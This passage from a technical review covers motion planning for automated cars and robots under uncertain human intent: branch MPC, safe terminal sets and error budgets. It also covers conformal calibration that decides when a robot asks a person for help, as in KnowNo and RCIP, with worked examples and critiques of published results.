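Suppose the predictor lists $M$ modes, each with a forecast path $\hat Y^{(m)}$ and a calibrated radius $q^{(m)}$. The planner computes one trajectory $x^{(m)}$ with commands $u^{(m)}$ for each mode, all starting from the car's present state, over a horizon of $H$ steps:

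$$\min_{u^{(1)},\dots,u^{(M)}}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,J(x^{(m)},u^{(m)})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x^{(m)}_{\tau+1}=f(x^{(m)}_\tau,u^{(m)}_\tau),\qquad \|x^{(m)}_\tau-\hat Y^{(m)}_\tau\|\ \ge\ d+q^{(m)}_\tau\ \text{ for every } m \text{ and } \tau,$$

$$u^{(m)}_\tau=u^{(m')}_\tau\ \text{ for every pair of modes and every } \tau<t_b .$$

The last line keeps the commands identical until the branching time $t_b$. Control engineers call this condition non-anticipativity, because it stops the plan from using information the car does not have yet. Since the trajectories coincide up to $t_b$, the shared segment has to avoid every mode's tube. After $t_b$, each trajectory only has to avoid its own mode's tube.

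Zheng and colleagues point out that the branching time $t_b$ connects two familiar kinds of planner. With $t_b=0$, the problem splits into a separate plan for each mode, which is right if the car already knows the mode. With $t_b$ beyond the horizon, all the trajectories are the same, so the result is a single plan that is safe in every mode.

The weights $w_m$ are usually the estimated probabilities of the modes. They affect the objective but not the distance constraints, so the plan for a turn with a weight of 1% must still keep the full safety distance. As usual in MPC, the car carries out only the first command, which belongs to the shared segment, and then replans.

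### The junction with two branches

In the running example, one branch of the tree keeps driving at 10 m/s and the other stops within 30 m. The two branches can share full speed for the 1.75 seconds before the car has to brake. A calibrated margin shortens this time. If the tube for the turning car reaches 2 m closer than the forecast, the automated car has to stop within 28 m. Its stopping distance is 12.5 m, so it can travel 15.5 m, or 1.55 seconds, before braking. Each further metre of margin shortens the time it has to watch the other driver by another tenth of a second.

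If recognising a turn takes 2.5 seconds, the car cannot keep its full speed that long. At a constant shared speed $v$ and with no margin, it covers $2.5v$ metres before it knows and then needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop. The two distances must fit into 30 m:

$$2.5\,v+\frac{v^2}{8}\ \le\ 30,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\ \le\ -10+\sqrt{340}\ \approx\ 8.4\ \text{m/s}.$$

With the 2 m margin, the limit falls to 8.0 m/s.

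The weights determine which plan the car chooses from those the constraints allow. Suppose that the turn becomes visible after 1.5 seconds and that the penalty is the squared acceleration or deceleration multiplied by its duration. The car can brake at 1.67 m/s² from the start and regain its speed at the same rate if the driver goes straight. Or it can hold its speed for 1.5 seconds and then brake at 3.33 m/s² if the driver turns.

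| | Brake gently from the start | Hold speed, then brake if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the driver turns | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Cost if the driver goes straight | 8.3 | 0 |
| Average cost with 10% turning | 9.2 | 3.3 |

The branching planner holds its speed because it counts the hard braking only in the 10% of encounters where it happens. Early braking would be better if more than a third of drivers turned. A single-plan planner compares only 16.7 with 33.3, so it starts braking immediately.

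### What ordinary replanning recovers

Suppose a car with a single plan replans as it drives. It always follows the gentlest plan that still stops in time, and accelerates at 2 m/s² once the other driver has visibly gone straight. If the other driver's choice becomes visible after 1.5 seconds, the car arrives about 0.3 seconds later than one that never slowed down, compared with no delay for the branching plan and the eight seconds assumed for a full stop.

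If recognition takes 2.5 seconds, the single plan has slowed the car to 5.8 m/s by then, and the delay grows to about one second. A branching plan that slows the car steadily at about 0.9 m/s² has it moving at 7.8 m/s at that point, and the delay is about 0.4 seconds.

Replanning therefore recovers most of the loss, except the part caused by braking before the car has any new information. The size of this part depends on the cost function, because a planner that did not penalise hard braking could also hold full speed until the last moment. The loss is larger in manoeuvres such as merging, where the car should go ahead of the other vehicle in one mode and behind it in another. There may be no single plan that is safe in both modes and still completes the manoeuvre.

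### From two paths to branch MPC

Hardy and Campbell's 2013 planner already had this structure. As Bajcsy and colleagues restate it, the planner minimises the cost of the shared segment plus the cost of each continuation, weighted by the belief in its mode. It penalises the shared segment for coming close to any of the predicted paths, but each continuation only for coming close to the path of its own mode.

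*Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to trees that branch more than once. In its model, the other vehicle chooses among a few policies, such as keeping its speed, slowing down or changing lane. The program builds a scenario tree by simulating every policy for a fixed number of steps, after which the vehicle chooses again. The planner then computes a tree of the same shape for the automated car. The probabilities of the policies depend partly on what the automated car does, so this planner also models people's responses.

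These probabilities may be wrong, so Chen and colleagues offer a more cautious objective, the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over the worst share κ of outcomes. For a tree, the planner may multiply any branch's probability by up to 1/κ, provided that the probabilities still add up to one, and it plans for the combination with the highest expected cost. In the running example, κ = 0.9 raises the probability of a turn from 10% to 11%, κ = 0.5 raises it to 20%, and κ = 0.1 raises it to 100%. With the costs in the table above, the car would brake early if κ were below 0.3.

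In a simulation, the automated car had to overtake another vehicle and move in front of it, while that vehicle might change into the automated car's lane. With κ = 0.9, the car completed the manoeuvre. With κ = 0.1, it stayed behind, as did a car with a single plan that avoided every possible path of the other vehicle. Chen and colleagues illustrate this difference with individual runs and don't report success rates.

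They also tested the planner on a four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, that had to get past a second, remote-controlled robot. At one moment, it planned to walk straight to the goal if the other robot stopped and to step aside if the other robot kept walking. The optimisation sometimes became unstable because the solution changed too much between time steps. The researchers fixed this by penalising large changes, but the planner could still settle on a poor solution.

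Two features of this planner weaken the case that it is safe. Chen and colleagues replace the safety constraints with penalties, and in the basic version they multiply each branch's penalties by its probability. Coming too close in a branch with a probability of 1% then adds a hundredth of the penalty it would add if that branch were certain, so the planner may accept it. The tree also lets the car's responses differ one time step after the other vehicle has chosen a policy, so the plan relies on the car recognising that choice almost immediately.

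Later work kept the tail-risk objective. *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024) likewise addresses possible errors in the estimated branch probabilities, and optimises against the worst probabilities within a permitted range.

### How much branching gained in simulation

Mustafa and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. Their planner, RACP, generates many candidate first segments instead of fixing the shape of the car's path in advance, and discards those that are too risky when all the modes are considered together. It then extends each remaining segment with continuations for every mode, checks them against that mode alone and keeps the lowest-cost one for each mode. The total cost weights these continuations by the current belief, which the planner updates with Bayes' rule as the other vehicles move.

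RACP was tested in CommonRoad, a motion-planning simulator, in an overtaking manoeuvre (30 runs) and at a T-junction and an intersection with two other vehicles each (100 runs each). The comparison planners included one that makes a single plan for all modes, one that plans only for the most likely mode, and a version of RACP that uses the predictor's own probabilities instead of the updated belief.

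| Average speed (m/s) | Overtaking | T-junction | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely mode only | 17.6 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| RACP | 17.1 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| RACP without belief update | 16.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Single plan for all modes | 14.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The car with a single plan never managed to overtake. It was 13% slower than RACP at the T-junction and 28% slower at the intersection. The single-plan car also replanned at every step with updated beliefs, so this difference measures what branching adds to ordinary replanning. The belief update accounted for about half of the gain at the T-junction and about a quarter at the intersection.

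The planner that considered only the most likely mode was the fastest and the only one that collided. Its reported collision rates, between 2.7% and 3.9%, cannot be percentages of runs, because 100 runs can only give whole percentages and one of the rates is 3.94%. The other planners' lack of collisions is weak evidence that they are safe, because a planner with a 1% chance of colliding in each run would have a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

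RACP was faster, but at the T-junction its peak acceleration or braking averaged 2.9 m/s², against 1.2 m/s² for the single plan, and its smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 1.6 m, against 2.1 m. Mustafa and colleagues attribute both differences to the car waiting longer before it decides to brake, as the car in the running example does when it holds its speed.

In the overtaking test, the branch MPC of Chen and colleagues took 4.7 seconds to finish the manoeuvre, compared with 3.8 seconds for RACP. The two planners search for paths in different ways, so the time difference may not come from how they handle the branches. RACP multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity, which depends on the masses and speeds of the vehicles, and limits the highest value at any single step to 0.05. This is not the same as limiting the chance of a collision to 5%. If no candidate meets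 the limit, the car follows the least risky one.

### Keeping the tree small

The number of branches grows quickly with the number of people. Three vehicles with three modes each can combine in 27 ways, and a full tree needs a continuation for every combination. Chen and colleagues solved problems involving one other vehicle in under a tenth of a second and left larger scenes to future work. RACP averaged 135 milliseconds with one other vehicle, 186 with two and 204 with three, though Mustafa and colleagues had not yet parallelized the code.

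Repeated branching makes the problem worse. If the other driver can choose between two actions at each of ten steps, the tree has 1,024 end points. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025) let the tree branch only during its first few steps, then extend each branch with one typical future. With two branching steps, the tree would have four end points. They also argue that strong interactions are rare in traffic, and train a neural network to choose a simple controller most of the time and a more elaborate one when needed. They report that this switching improves driving and reduces computing time.

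Zhong and colleagues' CoPlanner generates the branches with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into trajectories. It first generates several short joint movements of all the vehicles and discards the unsafe ones. If all of them are unsafe, the car brakes. Otherwise, CoPlanner holds each remaining movement fixed while the network completes it in several ways. The planner then selects the path with the best average score, so the result shares a first segment with many generated futures but does not contain a separate response to each. Because the average weights each future equally, it can also favour a path that does very badly in one future and well in the rest.

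In *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, Manas and Paschke (2026) argue for dropping the branches. Their car follows a single trajectory that must keep its distance from every predicted path of every vehicle. With three vehicles and three modes each, this takes nine distance constraints per time step, but the number of commands to compute does not grow. When a nearby vehicle's two likeliest modes have similar probabilities, the planner can put off its decision for a tenth of a second and carry out a simple command, if a separate check finds that command safe.

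In simulations of six highway and intersection scenarios, this planner had the highest success rate of those tested, with no collisions. This result is a serious objection to the extra computation a tree requires, and it fits the calculation in the running example, where frequent replanning already recovered most of the delay. The horizon also matters. The planner looks only three seconds ahead and does not require the trajectory to end in a state from which the car can remain safe, so its plan has to allow for fewer possibilities than a single plan that must include a complete stop.

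### Choosing the branching time

The car can't branch until it can tell the modes apart, and it must branch while the shared segment still leaves a safe continuation for every mode. In the running example, that gives it 1.75 seconds at full speed. If it can tell the modes apart sooner, it can keep its speed; otherwise, the shared segment has to be slower.

The simplest method is to fix the branching time in advance, but if that time is too early, the plan relies on knowledge the car will not yet have. In the running example, a car that is still uncertain at the branching time can take the stopping branch, which is safe in both modes. A merging car may have no such option, because if it is alongside the other vehicle when it has to choose, moving ahead is dangerous in one mode and dropping back may be dangerous in the other.

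Bajcsy and colleagues compute the branching time as the longest time the robot might need to identify the mode. They model the robot's belief as part of a system driven by the person's movements, then search for the movements that keep the belief below a chosen level, 90% in their example, for as long as possible. To exclude a driver who never completes the manoeuvre, they allow only movements with a probability of at least 0.27 under the driver's true intent. They repeat the calculation for each intent and take the longest resulting time as $t_b$.

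The running example shows what such a search looks for. If each observed movement is five times as likely from a driver who is turning as from one going straight, three observations raise the probability of a turn from 10% to above 90%. This takes 1.5 seconds at two observations a second. If the driver is hesitant, each movement may be only 2.5 times as likely from a turning driver as from one going straight. The car would then need five observations, or 2.5 seconds, and the branching time has to allow for this.

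The confidence threshold for ruling out a turn has to be higher than 90%. Because 90% of drivers go straight, a car with a 90% threshold would rule out a turn before its first observation of the driver.

In the simulations of Bajcsy and colleagues, committing to one intent after a third of a second led to collisions both when the planner started with the wrong belief and when it started with equal probabilities. With equal probabilities, the smallest gap averaged −0.76 m. When the planner used the computed branching time, the smallest gap averaged between 0.54 and 0.58 m for every starting belief.

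The cars also got closer to their goal with the computed branching time than with a single plan for both intents, finishing an average of 2.3 to 5.3 m away, depending on the starting belief, compared with 6.9 m. However, the gaps between the cars had a standard deviation of about 0.8 m across runs, which was larger than the average gap, so the averages do not show that every run was free of contact.

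The worst case can be very cautious, and Mustafa and colleagues object that the calculation becomes too large with several vehicles. Researchers have therefore developed rules that adjust the branching time while the car drives. Zheng and colleagues describe several:

- MARC, a planner published in 2023, branches at the latest time at which the car's own paths for the different modes are still close together.
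- Other planners wait until the predicted positions in the different modes hardly overlap, using a statistical measure of the distance between two distributions.
- Bouzidi and colleagues (2025) compute the latest time at which the shared segment still has a safe continuation for every mode.
- Elango and colleagues (2025) let the optimisation choose the branching time together with the path.

Engineers have to tune the thresholds in the first two rules. Bouzidi and colleagues' rule determines how long the car can wait, but the car may not have identified the mode by then.

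Mustafa and colleagues tested how much the choice of branching time matters at their T-junction. A fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds gave an average speed of 7.02 m/s, compared with 7.05 m/s for an ideal branching time computed with knowledge of the other drivers' true intentions. Two adaptive rules, MARC's and one based on how soon the belief should become certain, gave 6.83 and 6.91 m/s, with slightly lower risk. The comparison favours the fixed value because the researchers had selected it for this kind of scenario. When they shortened it to 2 seconds or less, the car sometimes could not find a path within the risk limit.

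### Where each branch has to end

A plan covers only a few seconds, so a branch can satisfy every constraint within that time and still lead to a collision just afterwards. If the stopping branch in the running example covered only two seconds, it could end at full speed 10 m before the crossing point, even though stopping takes 12.5 m.

To prevent this, the planner requires each branch to end in a safe terminal set $S_m$:

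$$x^{(m)}_H\in S_m\quad\text{for every mode }m .$$

Every state in $S_m$ is safe in mode $m$, and from each one the car has a command that keeps it in the set, so it can remain safe indefinitely. A car stopped before the crossing point is in such a set, provided that nobody drives into it there, but a car stopped on the crossing point is not, as the Cruise collision showed.

This requirement leads to recursive feasibility. Suppose every branch of the car's tree ends in its safe set, and the car carries out the first command. At the next step, the planner can take the rest of each branch and add one command that keeps the car in the safe set. This gives a complete new tree, so the planner always has at least one solution, although it may find a better one.

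The argument has three conditions. First, the car must move as its model predicts. Second, new forecasts must not rule out positions that the old ones allowed, which was the failure that Stamouli and colleagues found in the single-path planner. Third, the branching moment must not move further into the future. If a planner always branches 2.4 seconds ahead and replans every 0.2 seconds, the new branches must stay together for 0.2 seconds longer than the old ones did. The old branches have already separated by then, so they no longer form a valid tree.

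Engineers can let the branching time count down or include one branch that is safe in every mode. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes the second approach. Its planner keeps a contingency trajectory that avoids the predicted set of positions the other vehicle could reach. At the next step, both branches can continue along the rest of this trajectory, so the old plan stays valid. However, when the planner looks a fixed time ahead, the paper's proof requires the predicted set to stay unchanged for longer than the planning horizon, so it does not cover a planner that updates the set more often.

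Geurts and colleagues (2025), whose work Zheng and colleagues summarise, apply terminal sets to merging. A car can stay safely behind or ahead of the other vehicle for as long as necessary, but not beside it. Their safe set therefore has two separate parts, and a branch may end in either. They prove that the planner remains feasible under bounded disturbances.

Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planner, published in 2018 and developed further in 2021, lets the car follow an intended path only while it also has a verified emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. This avoids computing a complete safe set. If the planner cannot verify a new manoeuvre, the car carries out the last verified one. The plan resembles a tree with two branches and a very short shared segment, but the emergency branch has to be safe whatever the other vehicles do within the assumed rules, so the car does not need to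 recognise their intentions.

Zheng and colleagues write that the method ensures recursive feasibility, while Mustafa and colleagues write that it does not. Both statements can be true if they refer to different assumptions. The last verified manoeuvre remains available if the final state stays safe indefinitely and other drivers behave as assumed, but it may not if another driver breaks the rules. Zheng and colleagues themselves warn that the emergency manoeuvre could cause a collision in that case.

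### An error budget for the tree

A branching plan can fail in ways that a single plan cannot. Even if the plan satisfies all its constraints, the car is safe only if the person's true mode is in the tree, the person's path stays inside the tube for that mode, and the car identifies the mode before the branches separate. If all three hold throughout the run, the car follows the right branch, and the triangle inequality keeps it at least $d$ from the person.

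Engineers could use Boole's inequality to divide a total allowance of 5% among the three conditions as follows. These illustrative figures do not come from a tested system.

| What goes wrong | Allowed probability |
|---|---|
| The person's mode is missing from the tree | 2% |
| The mode is in the tree, but the path leaves its tube | 2% |
| The car does not identify the mode in time | 1% |
| Total | at most 5% |

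Each figure must cover the whole run, including all the replanning, and needs its own evidence. Calibrating the tubes for each mode at a 2% failure rate takes at least 49 recorded examples of that mode. If only 10% of drivers turn, engineers need about 490 encounters to record 49 turns.

For the other two figures, engineers can count failures in independent test encounters. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of drivers do something outside the list, they need 149 encounters in which every driver's behaviour is on it. To be equally confident that identification fails in less than 1% of encounters, they need 299 encounters without a mistake. A 99% probability computed by the car's software can't replace this test, because it depends on the model of the driver. The budget also assumes that the car follows its commands exactly, always finds a feasible plan and does not change how the person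 behaves.

The planner can trade one allowance against another. A larger allowance for the tubes permits smaller margins, and in the running example each metre cut from the margins gives the car another tenth of a second to identify the mode.

Calibrating the existing branches cannot make up for a missing one. Suppose 3% of oncoming drivers begin to turn and then stop across the automated car's lane, but the tree contains only a complete turn and going straight. The missing mode alone then exceeds its allowance, and the total rises to 6%. Engineers who remove unlikely branches to save computing time have to count the probability of those branches against the same allowance.

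A tree guarantees nothing about the modes it omits. If it omits the possibility that the other driver stops in the car's lane, the car may already have chosen to drive on when that happens, and the plan doesn't ensure that it still has room to brake. Engineers can add a branch that guards against everything the other vehicle could physically do, but this brings back much of the caution that branching was meant to remove.

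## Asking the person when the plans disagree

A branching plan relies on the person's movements to reveal their intent before the branches separate. If the person can answer questions, the robot can ask about their intent instead. In Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), by Lidard and colleagues, the robot asks only when the person's possible intents call for different actions. Calibration limits both how often the robot acts wrongly and how often it asks.

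### From intents to a question

At each decision, an RCIP robot goes through five steps:

1. A predictor scores every intent on a fixed list. The scores add up to one.
2. The robot keeps the intents whose score is at least a threshold λ.
3. A planner computes the best action for each of these intents.
4. The robot merges intents that lead to the same action and adds up their scores.
5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person for their intent and carries out the matching action. If none remains, it stops and the task has failed.

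In Lidard and colleagues' example, a robot arm has to put a carrot into one of three bins that a person has started to fill. The person may want it with the vegetables, the produce, the toys or the orange items. Vegetables and produce share a bin, so the four intents give three actions. If the scores are 0.30 for vegetables, 0.25 for produce, 0.08 for toys and 0.37 for orange items, all four intents pass a threshold of 0.05. All three bins remain possible, so the robot asks. If the next item is a cabbage that scores 0.50 for vegetables and 0.45 for produce, only those two intents pass a threshold of 0.2. They lead to the same bin, so the robot doesn't need to ask.

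The order of the steps can cause a mistake. With a threshold of 0.35, only "orange items" remains after step 2, so the robot puts the carrot in the orange bin without asking, even though the vegetable bin has a combined score of 0.55. Merging the intents before applying the threshold, as the coverage proof does, would prevent this.

### KnowNo, the predecessor

RCIP builds on KnowNo, which *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then scores all five as answers to a multiple-choice question. The robot keeps the options that score above a threshold set by conformal prediction. It acts if only one is left and otherwise asks the person. If it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave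 when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, it should keep both options and ask which one.

In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. KnowNo's plans were right in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%, while the robot's own best guesses were right in 41%. But with KnowNo, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. To reach the same success rate, a simpler rule, which keeps the highest-scoring options until their scores add up to a chosen total, needed help in every trial.

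KnowNo has one adjustable number, the threshold, and does not guarantee anything about how often the robot asks. RCIP adds a limit on how often the robot asks and adjusts a second number, the temperature.

### Why the temperature matters

A neural network produces a raw score $G$ for each intent, and the usual formula turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{G/\theta}$, where θ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. It doesn't change their order within a task, but it does change how they compare across tasks, which matters because all tasks share a single threshold.

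Tasks A and B are invented examples. Task A has ten possible actions, with raw scores of 2 for one wrong action, 1.8 for the right one and 0 for the other eight. Task B has two possible actions, with raw scores of 1.2 for the right one and 0 for the other.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, highest-scoring action (wrong) | 34% | 17% |
| Task A, right action | 28% | 15% |
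| Task B, right action | 77% | 60% |
| Task B, wrong action | 23% | 40% |

At temperature 1, a threshold of 25% keeps the right action in both tasks, and the robot asks only in task A, where its best guess is wrong. At temperature 3, the threshold has to drop to 15% to keep the right action in task A. Both actions in task B then pass too, so the robot asks an unnecessary question.

### Testing thousands of settings

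Lidard and colleagues tried 2,000 thresholds at each of five temperatures, for a total of 10,000 settings. The rank rule of conformal prediction can't choose among them, because it sets one number and controls one kind of error. Picking the setting that looks best on the calibration data is unsafe. If 100 unsafe settings each had an independent 1% chance of looking safe, at least one would look safe 63% of the time.

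RCIP therefore uses a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. For each setting, engineers start from the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit α, and they certify the setting only if the calibration data contradict this strongly enough. They measure the strength of the evidence with a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing so few errors if the setting were in fact unsafe. With an observed error rate $\hat R$ below α in $N$ examples, the p-value is

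$$p=\min\Big(e^{-N h(\hat R,\alpha)},\ \ e\cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(N,\alpha)\le N\hat R\big)\Big),\qquad h(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(N,\alpha)$ is the number of errors in $N$ independent trials that each fail with probability α.

RCIP's simulations used 400 examples, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.01. A setting with a true error rate of exactly 15% would make 60 errors on average. A setting can make at most 41 errors and pass a single test, since 41 errors give a p-value of 0.0094 and 42 give 0.0148. Its observed error rate must therefore be about 10% or lower to support the claim that its true rate is at most 15%. When each example either is an error or isn't, Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow an exact binomial test without the factor $e$, which a setting could pass with up to 43 errors.

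Testing many settings requires a stricter standard for each one. Dividing δ equally among 10,000 settings would allow each only 27 errors. Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this loss. Before looking at the calibration data, engineers order the settings, starting with the one they expect to be safest. They then test them in that order and stop at the first that fails. They can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. If they run a separate sequence for each of the five temperatures, each sequence gets a fifth of δ, which allows 37 errors per setting. Lidard and colleagues do not mention stopping in their printed updating rule, but the guarantee depends on it.

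All the certified settings simultaneously meet the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Engineers can therefore choose any of them, such as the one that results in the fewest questions, without testing again.

### Limiting errors and questions together

With a lower threshold, the robot misses the right action less often but usually asks more. To limit both misses and questions, engineers compute a p-value for each and certify a setting only if both are small enough. For a single decision, a 30% limit on asking allows questions in at most 95 of 400 examples.

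Most tasks involve several decisions, so the limits have to hold for the whole run. In one of the RCIP simulations, a robot that never asked chose correctly at 94% of its steps but completed only 59% of runs without a mistake. Like KnowNo, RCIP therefore gives each run a single score, as in the calibration of a forecast path. RCIP's score is the lowest merged score that the right action received at any step. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes language models for this kind of planning, also scores each task by its worst step.

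The limit on asking is harder to apply to whole runs because, in the calibration runs, the robot has taken the right action at every earlier step. After a wrong action, it is in a situation the calibration data do not cover, and it may ask more often there. Lidard and colleagues allow for this by adding the limit on missed actions to the limit on asking. With 15% for missed actions, guaranteeing that the robot asks in at most 30% of runs requires a calibrated asking limit of 15%, so it may ask in only 41 of the 400 calibration runs instead of 95. If it asked in 27% of them, the lowest limit that could be guaranteed for new runs would be about 48%.

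In a simulation by Lidard and colleagues, the number of certified settings fell to zero as the limits on errors and questions tightened. More data can help when the evidence is too weak to certify a setting, but some combinations of limits are impossible to meet with a given predictor. If the robot's best guesses succeed in 59% of runs, it has to ask in at least 26% of runs to reach 85%, because a question can turn at most one failed run into a success. When a combination is impossible, the user has to accept more errors or more questions, or find a better predictor.

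### Four experiments

Lidard and colleagues tested RCIP in two simulations and on two real robot setups:

- **Hallway navigation:** two cars had to swap ends of a room by way of five hallways, each wide enough for one car. A simulated driver chose a hallway at random, and the robot car could ask which one.
- **Social navigation:** a simulated four-legged robot helped a person collect household objects without coming within a metre of them.
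- **Sorting by category:** a robot arm sorted items into three bins, and GPT-4V, a model that handles images and text, scored the bins from photographs.
- **Two-arm sorting:** a robot with two arms took an object from a person and put it in one of five bins, with 31 possible intents.

The version of KnowNo in the comparison used the same list of intents as RCIP but a fixed temperature.

| | Target success | RCIP: success | RCIP: runs with help | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: runs with help | No questions: success |
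|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway navigation | 85% | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Social navigation | 85% | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| Sorting by category | 75% | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Two-arm sorting | 75% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

The published summary gives the reduction in help as 8–58%, which matches the percentage-point differences from KnowNo. An earlier version by Lidard and colleagues gave 5–30% in one place and 8–87% in another.

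The hallway result is the clearest success. Raising the success rate from 59% to 86% requires asking questions in at least 27% of runs, and RCIP asked in 27%. By this measure, about half of KnowNo's questions were unnecessary.

The social navigation result is harder to explain. The robot almost never asked, so asking can't account for its gain of 25 percentage points, and it must have chosen better actions on its own. Lidard and colleagues credit the temperature and the merging of intents, which together can change which action ranks first, but the results do not separate the two effects. Similarly, in the hallway with a better predictor, success rose from 68% to 87% although the robot asked in only 4% of runs.

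On real robots, the gains were small and the robot asked for help in most runs. Always asking would have added little to the person's work, and it would have removed the planning errors if people always answer correctly. A cruder rule, which asked whenever the predictor's scores were too evenly spread, succeeded in 94% of two-arm sorting runs and asked for help in 88%.

Some of the hardware figures also need careful reading. In two-arm sorting, RCIP asked in 85% of runs but succeeded in 75%, although a correct answer should always lead to the right action. The success rate therefore seems to count only runs in which the right action was among those the robot had kept. In sorting by category, RCIP reportedly needed help in 93% of steps but 87% of runs. These figures can't both be right if every run has six steps, because a run counts as needing help if any of its steps does.

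### How much is a question worth?

One way to compare the results is to divide the share of runs with questions by the gain in success. For each failure it avoided, RCIP needed help in about one run in the hallway, 2.4 in two-arm sorting and 4.8 in sorting by category, compared with 2.1, 2.7 and 5.8 for KnowNo. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how serious the failure is. Interrupting someone five times would be worthwhile to prevent a collision, but not to keep one carrot out of the wrong bin.

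*PACT* (2026), which studies robots that assist people over a series of tasks, combines both quantities in one score by dividing accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. Two-arm sorting has one step per run, so the formula applies directly. RCIP gets 0.75/1.85 = 0.41, KnowNo gets 0.39 and a robot that never asks gets 0.40. By this measure, asking was hardly worthwhile. However, the formula uses a fixed trade-off between questions and mistakes, and it doesn't account for how serious a mistake is.

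In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) cite research finding that clarifications make up about 11% of exchanges when one person follows another's instructions. They argue that a robot should always ask about personal preferences, such as which mug someone wants, but seldom about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables for a salad. They tested KnowNo and two related methods on 2,000 kitchen instructions with four language models, including GPT-4. All the methods struggled to tell when an instruction was ambiguous. They conclude that the models' probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. Poor uncertainty estimates don't break the coverage guarantee, but they lead to more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with the weaker GPT-3.5 on kitchen tasks, the share that involved questions rose from 67% to 86%.

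Several newer systems are designed to ask the user fewer questions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, consults a second language model before it turns to the user. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to teams, in which an uncertain robot can also get help from other robots. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a system for a person working with a drone that asks only questions whose answers would change the plan. This reduced interaction cost by 51.9% compared with other methods, and every task still succeeded. The system infers the person's goal from their movements during the task.

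### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee assumes that the person's intent is on the list. If someone wants the carrot in a lunchbox but only the vegetable bin passes the threshold, RCIP puts the carrot in the bin without asking. KnowNo's "option not listed here" lets the person supply a missing action, but only if that option passes the threshold.

Lidard and colleagues also assume that the person can put their intent into words and will give a useful answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming correct answers and tries to make the questions easier to answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests robots with a simulated helper whose answers are right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%.

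With such a helper, the failure rate can exceed α. If the robot needs one answer in each run with help, and anything but a right answer causes a failure, Boole's inequality gives

$$P(\text{failure})\ \le\ \alpha+(\text{share of runs with help})\times(\text{share of answers that are not right}).$$

For the hallway, this is 15% + 27% × 20%, or 20.4%. For a robot that asks in 58% of runs, as KnowNo did, it is 26.6%. A stricter α does not always make such a robot safer, because the robot asks more questions and so gets more bad answers. Asking again after an unhelpful reply would recover part of the loss.

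Even after a person answers correctly, the robot can fail at the task, for example by dropping the object. In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, a mobile robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, below the 85% target. In two-arm sorting with RCIP, 75% of plans were right, but the robot succeeded in only 67% of the 30 scenarios it carried out.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, call it unrealistic to assume that a robot executes its plans flawlessly, so they build the robot's abilities into the calibration. Their robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A model that handles images and text describes these results in words and scores how well each fits the instruction. It also scores the option "none of the above". If only one movement remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several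 options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to steer the arm and uses the correction for further training.

In simulation, people had to intervene for about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 20% and 27% for two earlier methods of collecting corrections. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do. It also holds only on average over calibration sets, and Yuan and colleagues used only 80 instructions for calibration. With so few, the true coverage typically varies by about four percentage points between sets.

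### A kitchen and a junction

A household robot can usually wait for an answer. It can safely hold the carrot over the table for a minute, and the person who gave the instruction is nearby and wants the task to succeed. A wrong guess is often easy to correct.

At the junction in the running example, the automated car has 1.75 seconds at full speed before it must brake. If the oncoming driver needed three seconds to notice a signal, understand it and reply, the automated car would have to approach at no more than 7.6 m/s to stop in time if no answer came. If the reply took five seconds, the limit would be 5.3 m/s. The other driver may also ignore the question, or flash their headlights in a way that could mean "go" or "watch out". The hallway simulation avoided these difficulties because its driver always revealed the right hallway when asked.

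A car can still signal to other drivers, but it must treat a reply as another observation that may be late or wrong. Until the reply makes the driver's intent clear enough, the car's plan must keep a branch in which it stops before the crossing point.

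## When people react to the robot

A car that cannot communicate with other drivers has to infer their intentions from their movements, which depend partly on what the car does. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem assumes that people behave the same way whatever the robot does. When people react to the robot, a new plan can change their behaviour and invalidate the calibration that the plan relies on.

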